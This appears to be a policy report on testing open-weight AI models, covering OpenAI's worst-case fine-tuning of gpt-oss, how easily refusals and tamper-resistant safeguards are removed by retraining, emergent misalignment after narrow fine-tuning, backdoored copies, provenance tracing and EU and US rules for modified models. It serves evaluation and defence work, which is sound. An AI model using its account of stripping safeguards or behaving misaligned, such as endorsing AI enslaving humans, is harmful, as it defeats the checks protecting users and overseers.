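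In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer acts as a hostile user before releasing the model. It trains a private copy to stop refusing, then trains that copy further to be as good as possible at something dangerous, such as hacking. It gives the copy the tools an attacker would have, measures what it can do, and compares its scores with a danger threshold and with the scores of models that people can already get.

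The result is still a lower bound, because Alder might miss the most effective modification. But it should be much closer to the true maximum than a refusal rate is. Outsiders can run the same test once the weights are public, but few have a large developer's training systems.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The best-documented example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how capable the model was compared with existing ones, and whether it would advance what people could do in biology and hacking. It also examines how far stronger methods could raise the model's scores, and how easily others could apply those methods after release.

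OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI trained a nearly finished copy of the model with its most effective internal reinforcement learning methods. It published only a general description of the training and kept the altered weights private.

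OpenAI easily trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained the model further on biology, with specialist material and a web browser, and ran four evaluations of its own. It compared the model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of its closed model o3 without refusals. The table shows the retrained model's results.

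| Evaluation | What it measures | Specialists' score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
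| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in unpublished procedures | Baseline set by 12 specialists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon evaluation because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the specialists. Testing only the released model would therefore have missed considerable ability. On ProtocolQA, the retrained version stayed below the specialists even after OpenAI added training material aimed at that weakness.

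SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more evaluations. On average across these, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The study is usually summarized as showing that the retrained model stayed below o3, which fits OpenAI's own biology evaluations better than SecureBio's.

To test hacking ability, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It then tested the model on a separate set of professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks, which required many steps in sequence. Training raised the score on the professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On the simulated networks, every model, including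 o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

Other ways of raising the hacking scores added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues point out that making that many attempts might suit someone using their own machines to search public code for flaws, but would probably put off anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

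Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Retraining probably helped less with hacking because gpt-oss had never refused in the hacking tests and browsing rarely helped. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills, so a little more practice at hacking didn't make much difference.

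OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

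OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models it was compared with, whose worst-case scores would presumably also rise with retraining. The study therefore probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead, which is a safer error than understating it. The absolute scores may be too low, however, because a more patient attacker might have got further. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and simple tools, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

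### What METR's review found

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training material and records of a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted, including five of the urgent ones.

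Some of the advice changed the results. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and an early version of that evaluation turned out to overestimate performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR cared about this evaluation because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already beaten the specialists.

METR's main remaining criticism is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which specialist scores it would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it set them. METR describes o3 as close to High. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how gpt-oss compares with o3, but not how far it was below the High threshold. A regulator relying on such tests would need the threshold in writing before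 the developer ran them.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for honest reasons and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could download that model without paying for the retraining, so the cost of retraining is a much weaker barrier than it looks if even one well-funded group shares its work.

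METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences in how the draft and the published study treated thresholds. As with data filters, keeping the method secret makes attacks harder, but a criminal learns little from knowing the score at which OpenAI would have withheld a model.

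### The safety gap

OpenAI's method takes a large budget and unusual expertise. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper measurement that other developers and outside researchers can make. It separates what a model knows from what it is willing to do. Its effective dangerous capability is

accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of harmful requests it complies with.

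The safety gap is this product after someone removes the safeguards, minus the product before.

Suppose Wren answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. After Alder removes the refusals from a private copy, accuracy falls to 68% and compliance rises to 95%. The table compares this result with those of two other hypothetical models.

| Model | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
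|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646 | 0.611 |
| A model with Wren's knowledge and almost no refusals | 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646 | 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646 | 0 |
| A model that knows nothing and guesses among four answers | 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 | 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 | 0.225 |

Wren's refusals hide almost all of its dangerous knowledge from an ordinary test. The other two rows show why a rule should not rely on the gap alone. A developer could reduce the gap to zero by never training the model to refuse, which would make nobody safer, and a harmless model that guesses would show a sizeable gap. A decision about publishing weights should depend mostly on the score after refusals are removed, compared with the score for guessing.

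The product of accuracy and compliance is also only a rough estimate of real danger. Dombrowski and colleagues measure accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. They measure compliance on a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful questions, with another AI model judging whether each reply complied. The product would not reveal that a model might comply most often where its answers are least accurate. A realistic set of dangerous requests with expert answers would be better, but the researchers knew of none and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

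Multiple-choice scores can mislead as well. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions in this collection, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They switched to a subset that models could not answer from the choices alone, and to a format that never shows the choices together.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied their measure to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and found that the gap widened as the models grew. Larger models tend to know more, and removing the refusals took very little training data, so a hostile user could get more out of them. A developer therefore cannot assume that the result for its smallest model holds for its largest.

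This measurement complements OpenAI's test but does not replace it, because the toolkit removes safeguards without trying to teach the model new dangerous skills. Measuring gpt-oss's hacking ability with and without safeguards would also have shown almost no gap, since the model never refused in the hacking tests. OpenAI had to look at the scores rather than the gap. The July 2025 version of the toolkit could retrain models of up to about 300 billion weights on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are several times that size.

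### How long do safeguards last?

If refusals are so easily removed, a developer might try to build safeguards that survive retraining. Researchers usually measure durability in steps, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In tests by other people, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps.

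Part of that difference may come from the units, since 300 steps of 16 examples each amount to 4,800 examples. But Casper and colleagues also describe defences that hold against one kind of tampering and fail against another, and results that change with small differences in the training settings. A developer who tests a defence only against the attack it was designed for will overestimate its strength. In 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that two defences designed to withstand retraining failed against simpler, well-known methods.

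Many developers have not attempted tamper-resistant safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed Z.AI's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models as having none.

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the final part of training, a gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

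On the harder question format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning a model trained to refuse mainly gets it to use information it already has, whereas the attacker had to teach the filtered models the subject itself.

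Ten thousand steps is not much training, however. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, while OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be getting good training data, but they consider it unclear how much that would slow an attacker. It would help if developers reported durability as a dangerous-capability score at several attacker budgets, in money and data, instead of as a number of steps.

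Filtering the training data, however carefully, also does not stop a model from using information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about the passages. A defence added after pretraining prevented the models from using such passages, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

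How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could find whatever a search tool can, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where somebody has to know what to search for and how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that models with the relevant knowledge may likewise search better than models without it. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

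OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two results are compatible if the effect of filtering depends on how much data is removed, since a model can still learn a subject from half of a large collection.

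Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering is the most durable safeguard known, but the good evidence for it comes from small models in biology. There is very little evidence for it in hacking, where open-weight models have recently advanced most visibly.

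### Which developers run these tests?

Few developers had reported a test like OpenAI's. When Dombrowski and colleagues looked in mid-2025, Meta mentioned evaluating its Llama models for weapons risks but gave no methods or results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Alibaba had published a short evaluation of Qwen 2.5, but apparently without trying to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues, whose review covers the models of 2025, knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

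The most systematic review of open-weight model evaluations comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations, mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the additional risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for evaluations proportionate to those risks and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

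A count of model families gives a small, weak model the same weight as a leading one, so it does not show how much dangerous capability went untested. It also does not separate developers that never ran a test from those that ran one and kept the results private. Either way, a company deciding whether to build on the model has no results to use. Still, at one family in 37, voluntary reporting is hardly an established practice.

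Governments have begun to test some of these models themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart on an earlier Moonshot model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. A score like this is another lower bound on a model's ability unless testers also train the model for hacking. OpenAI's results suggest that such training may add little to a model that already has extensive general training and does not refuse, but they come from one model in 2025.

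In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks and would publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

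These reports don't contradict each other, because the model might have been even more capable without Moonshot's changes. A regulator would want to know whether somebody with the weights can reverse the reduction in capability, and how easily. If Moonshot achieved it by training a finished model to do worse, the record of other defences added late in training gives little reason to expect it to last. A worst-case fine-tuning test would measure this directly by retraining the reduced model on hacking and tracking how quickly its scores return to those of a version without the reduction.

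The change since 2025 also limits what anyone can conclude from the gpt-oss study. In that study, no model made any progress on the simulated networks without hints. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. General weaknesses, such as giving up too soon, held gpt-oss back, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them. A reassuring result for one model therefore doesn't remove the need to test its successor. The comparison models also go out of date. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

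Assumptions about the attacker's software also need updating. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and described running it on Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) adds that the release came with software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This support helps honest customers, but it also saves a hostile user some of the engineering work. The attacker in OpenAI's study needed their own strong training software, whereas a worst-case test of Muse Spark Open should assume that the attacker already has the software and needs only chips, data and skill.

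## Does a test result hold after modification, and who must test again?

Suppose Wren has passed its tests and Alder publishes the weights. A month later, the hospital software supplier has fine-tuned Wren on old support tickets, a hobbyist has compressed it to fit on a laptop, and someone else has merged it with another model and uploaded the result under a new name. None of them intends harm, but Alder's results come from testing the original weights, and none of them is running those weights.

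### Harmless training, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can undo some of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned chat models on popular datasets of everyday requests and helpful answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of these before fine-tuning and to about 16% afterwards. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, the share rose from about 5% to over 30%.

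They suggested two reasons. A model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns new material. And examples in which the assistant always does what the user asks may teach it to comply with requests it used to refuse.

Both models are long out of date, but later evidence mostly agrees. In the 2025 comparison, open models tended to become less safe after ordinary fine-tuning. Such effects can surprise a frontier developer too, as they did Anthropic when its dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed accidental loss of safeguards as one of two main accident risks of open weights.

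A small test can detect a loss as large as the one Qi and colleagues measured. If the supplier sends 300 harmful requests to its version of Wren and gets no harmful answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate for requests of that kind is below 1%. If the true rate were 16%, it would expect about 48. The supplier needs a suitable set of requests and a way to judge the replies, and Alder could publish both with the model.

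### Narrow training, broad effects

A refusal test would not necessarily reveal emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some cases.

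The insecure code alone did not cause this, because the same kind of code did not make the model misbehave more broadly when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. One plausible explanation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would hide flaws in a customer's software, and then acted like that assistant elsewhere. Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training models with as few as 500 million weights on bad medical advice.

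An honest company is unlikely to train on 6,000 examples that are all harmful, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often the effect occurs by accident. The effect also seems fairly easy to reverse once somebody notices it. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples largely restored a misaligned model.

A company that fine-tunes Wren to write code will naturally check the code. Because of this finding, it also needs to retest how Wren answers questions about medicine, money and people, even though it changed nothing that obviously concerns those subjects.

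### Conversions and republished copies

A model can also change without further training. Casper and colleagues list pruning, quantization and merging among the changes that can impair safety. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that a merge can pass on one model's poor safety training along with its skills.

Some conversions are riskier than others. In a 2024 comparison by Hong and colleagues, models compressed to 4 bits per weight behaved about as safely as the originals, while pruning half of the weights did noticeable damage. This is some reassurance about the most common kind of compressed copy, but only if nobody has tampered with the original, because a tampered model can pass its tests as published and then misbehave after a routine conversion.

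Many people use converted copies because the original model is too large for their machines, and often a stranger made the copy. A user may end up with a model that has been fine-tuned, merged with another model and then compressed, without Alder having examined any of the resulting versions.

Information about the original model also gets lost. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload modified versions of a model do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions. Safety warnings could easily be lost in the same way. If Alder discovers a fault in Wren and announces it, someone running a renamed copy has no reason to think the announcement concerns them.

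### The European one-third rule

The European Union has the most detailed rule on when a modifier takes over a developer's duties. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but does not say when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's interpretation, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

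The Commission's indicator of such a difference is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the modifier does not know how much computing power that was and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, where 10^25 is the level above which the law presumes that a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 operations.

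The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models but miss big changes to small ones. The Commission also argues that whoever makes a modification above the threshold should assess how it changes the systemic risk, because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee this.

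A modifier who crosses the threshold is clearly required to repeat the safety tests only if the original was a systemic-risk model. The modifier then takes on all the duties for such models, including evaluating the new model and notifying the Commission. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data, cover only the modification.

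A different rule applies to Alder's own changes to Wren. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Wren has systemic risk, Alder must keep assessing it throughout that lifecycle, however small the update.

Fine-tuning services fall between the two. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example. The form of release can therefore determine who must assess the same change. If Alder sells fine-tuning and keeps the weights, it may count as the modifier. If a customer instead downloads Wren and trains it on the same examples, the customer is the modifier and almost certainly falls below the threshold.

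The Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The one-third rule seems unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the changes in the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, and none concerns modified models. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives one third as the threshold.

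The threshold for modifiers could still change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted the 10^25 figure updated, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising that figure would also raise the fixed threshold for modifiers who don't know how much computing power the original model took. The Commission's AI Office has also published further answers to companies' questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these explain how duties may shift with the degree of modification and with control over how the resulting system operates, a factor unrelated to computing power.

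### How far below the threshold is a typical change?

A common estimate for training a language model is six operations per active weight per token, two for running the text through the model and four for working out the corrections. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and only those count as active.)

Suppose Wren has 100 billion active weights and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The European threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. Somebody now fine-tunes Wren on a million tokens, enough for 5,000 short examples:

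6 × 100 billion × 1 million = 6 × 10^17 operations

That is about one 17-millionth of the threshold, but it can be enough training to remove a model's safeguards. Hostile users do this deliberately, though it may also happen through carelessness.

The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary training of the whole model, the rule depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer. By this estimate, Wren was trained on 50 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 17 trillion more to become a provider. Even the hostile fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood was about 600 times too small to make the attacker a provider.

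The threshold could instead apply to a company that continues pretraining an open model on a huge collection of new text, however careful the company is. It could also apply to one that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The Commission generally counts the computing power spent on generating private training data, including data the company throws away, so a company that generates such data may reach the threshold with much less text than the example suggests.

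Conversions add little to the computing power counted under the rule. Quantizing a model involves little or no training, and in distillation the computing power that trained the larger model does not count. Merging is harder to classify, because it takes almost no computation itself, but the Commission includes the power that trained the combined weights when it works out a model's total. It is therefore unclear whether somebody who merges Wren with another large model has made a tiny modification or an enormous one. Another problem is that if three companies modify Wren one after another, each using 30% of the original computing power, the last version has had 90% more training, but read literally the rule makes none of them a provider.

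The European Commission knew that few modifications would qualify, and it described the rule as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. That aim is reasonable, because requiring every small business that fine-tunes a model to produce the documentation expected of a model's developer would mostly generate paperwork.

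But the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and computing power is only an indicator of that. A version of Wren that has lost all its refusals arguably poses a significantly different systemic risk, however little computing power the change took. The guidelines allow for that argument, but the FAQ makes it harder to sustain because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

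The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not say who is responsible for compliance when somebody fine-tunes a model. One could infer from the Commission's reasoning that the original provider should foresee changes below the threshold and include them in its risk assessment. That would be a sensible reading, but the Commission has not stated it explicitly.

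### How California and New York treat modified models

California's SB 1047 would have assigned responsibility for those smaller changes. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the altered copy would have counted as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The developer would also have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

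This gave developers of open weights a strong reason to run worst-case fine-tuning tests. It also made them answerable for people they could not identify or stop, which was one of the main objections to the bill. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but their duty of care extended to other copies too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

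SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, puts much less weight on what outsiders do. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company appears to become a frontier developer only by using that much computing power itself, so almost nobody who downloads and modifies a model would qualify.

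New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a provision closer to SB 1047's. It would have required large developers to test whether people could modify their models in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. The act would also have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, whereas the European calculation largely leaves out distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

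The table shows how much computing power a modifier would need to take on a developer's duties, for two sizes of original model.

| Rule | Original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations | Original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original figure known | More than 10^25 | More than 6.7 × 10^25 |
| EU, original figure unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | More than 3.3 × 10^24 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original not covered | At least 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million |
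| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |

The compute needed to fine-tune on a million tokens is millions of times smaller than every figure in the table. For the larger model, the threshold is also 20 times higher for a European modifier who knows the original model's training compute, so modifiers have a reason to find it out. An open-weight developer that publishes its training compute therefore helps the people who build on its model.

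### Other reasons to test again

A rule could respond to a change in behaviour instead. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses two approaches. A tester can measure the change directly, by comparing the two versions' overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions. Alternatively, the tester can use indirect measures such as computing power and the amount of data. The Commission says the series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines, which use an indirect measure.

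Comparing only overall scores can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose Wren and a fine-tuned version both answer 900 of 1,000 safety questions well. The new version might still fail on 60 questions that Wren handled well and succeed on 60 that Wren got wrong. If the new failures all concern suicide or medication, a hospital would want to know. Some answers will differ by chance, so the tester should first run the original twice to see how often its answers change.

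If the need for testing depends on measured behaviour, somebody has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. A short screening test can solve this problem. If the model's answers to the 300 harmful requests and a broad set of ordinary questions change little, the original results can stand for the time being. If the answers change a lot, the modifier runs the full tests. Screening would catch the kind of accidental damage that Qi and Betley found, but not a backdoor or a dangerous skill that the questions do not cover.

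European law already covers change of purpose in its rules for AI systems, as opposed to models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for an ordinary use and repurposed for a high-risk area. If a company turns Wren into a tool that ranks job applicants, it can acquire a provider's duties without changing any weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment until December 2027. A change-of-purpose trigger works well when a sound model is put to an unsuitable use, but it is much less useful against a general-purpose copy that has no stated purpose and refuses no requests.

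Tse and colleagues ask developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A change in the form of release calls for retesting even if the model itself stays the same. For example, if Alder has sold access to Wren for a year and now wants to publish the weights, its tests of the hosted service with filters do not cover what people will receive.

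Another option is to place requirements on anyone who republishes a modified model. A badly fine-tuned copy of Wren is its maker's problem until they upload it, when it can become a problem for thousands of others. European law partly follows this reasoning, since it counts a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. But it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, which probably excludes many hobbyists' uploads.

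A full set of safety tests would be far too much to ask of hobbyists. A more realistic rule would require them to name the original model, describe their changes and publish the result of a short standard test. They could produce a statement like "Compressed from Wren to 4 bits; refused 291 of 300 harmful requests, against 294 for the original" in an afternoon, and it would be more useful than anything most people who download models have today. People who mean harm would lie or ignore the rule, so somebody else needs a way to check.

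### Tracing a copy to its original

If the uploader of a copy does not say which model it came from, its weights may still show this. Models trained separately start from different random weights, so their final weights should not match. A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use these similarities to judge whether two models were trained independently, and other methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone.

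A developer can also watermark its model in advance, for example by training in an unusual behaviour that it can later check for, or by spreading a faint pattern of noise across the weights. Watermarks that the generation software adds to a model's text are of little use here, because anyone who has the weights can switch that software off.

None of these methods works reliably on every copy. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning, quantization, merging and pruning can make some watermarks undetectable, and that researchers have no standard way to compare how well watermarks survive several changes in a row. Family-tree methods have mostly dealt with models that have one parent, so merged models, which have several, are a problem. Distilled models are also a problem because they may have a different structure from the model they imitate and share no weights with it. The methods also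 need to work when someone deliberately hides a model's origin.

A regulator mostly needs to know whether a new upload descends from one of the few models that had to pass a safety test. With 50 such models and 5,000 uploads a day, the platform would make 250,000 comparisons a day, far fewer than the roughly two trillion needed to compare every pair among two million models. Casper and colleagues say that testing a single pair takes little computation. If the test wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million, it would produce a false match about every four days, which a person could check.

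The UK government's AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the institute's researchers expected the main barrier to be getting the sites that distribute models to adopt the techniques.

Knowing a copy's parent model lets Alder's warning reach people who use renamed versions of Wren, though it does not establish that the copy is safe. Testers also need to know the parent to use methods that examine changes in weights, because those methods depend on comparing the copy with the right original.

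### Who is in a position to test?

Alder knows Wren best and has the most money for testing. It cannot test versions that do not exist yet, but before publication it could create likely ones by fine-tuning Wren on a few ordinary datasets and compressing it in the usual ways, then report how its safety scores change. If Wren refuses far fewer harmful requests after harmless training on customer service conversations, the supplier should know that before it starts its own training.

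The modifier knows what it changed and when, but it may be a hospital supplier with two engineers and no experience of safety testing. A short test designed by Alder would therefore help more than a general duty to evaluate. Tse and colleagues say that companies that adapt or deploy models need their own internal safety processes, because the developer's controls do not transfer with the weights. They acknowledge that responsibility remains unsettled when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

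Hosting platforms see more of these models than anyone else, but European law gives them few duties as hosts. If Alder uploads Wren to somebody else's site, the Commission regards Alder as the provider. That makes sense for a developer's duties, since the site did not train the model and could not document how Alder did, but it is a less convincing reason to require nothing of the site.

Casper and colleagues observe that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break the platforms' rules, because uploads are numerous and their designs vary. Full safety testing of every upload is therefore unrealistic. It would be easier to require platforms to check which model each upload is declared to be based on, display test results, pass on warnings from the original developer and keep a record of what they remove.

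Some tests are practical only for a platform or a specialist team. For example, Pallakonda and colleagues tried one method that compares a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. An ordinary user cannot afford to train the clean model, and even a platform would need the uploader to disclose the recipe.

The user can still check what a modified model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command an AI agent wants to run, without access to the model's weights. A small, fast classifier screens every command, and a larger language model reads the conversation behind the most suspicious ones to decide whether the user's request justifies them. On about 10,000 commands, their recommended version stopped every malicious one and wrongly stopped 1.73% of the legitimate ones, or about 17 a day for an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate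 commands daily. All the malicious commands were of a single kind, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds. The monitor works the same way whether the model is Alder's original or a copy of a copy, and the person running it does not have to know which.

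## What do governments now require for each form of release?

The rules Alder faces in December 2026 depend mainly on where it offers Wren, how much computing power it used and how capable the model is. Publishing the weights removes some duties in some places. Most of the rules concern misuse, and only a few official documents mention backdoors.

### The United States before 2026

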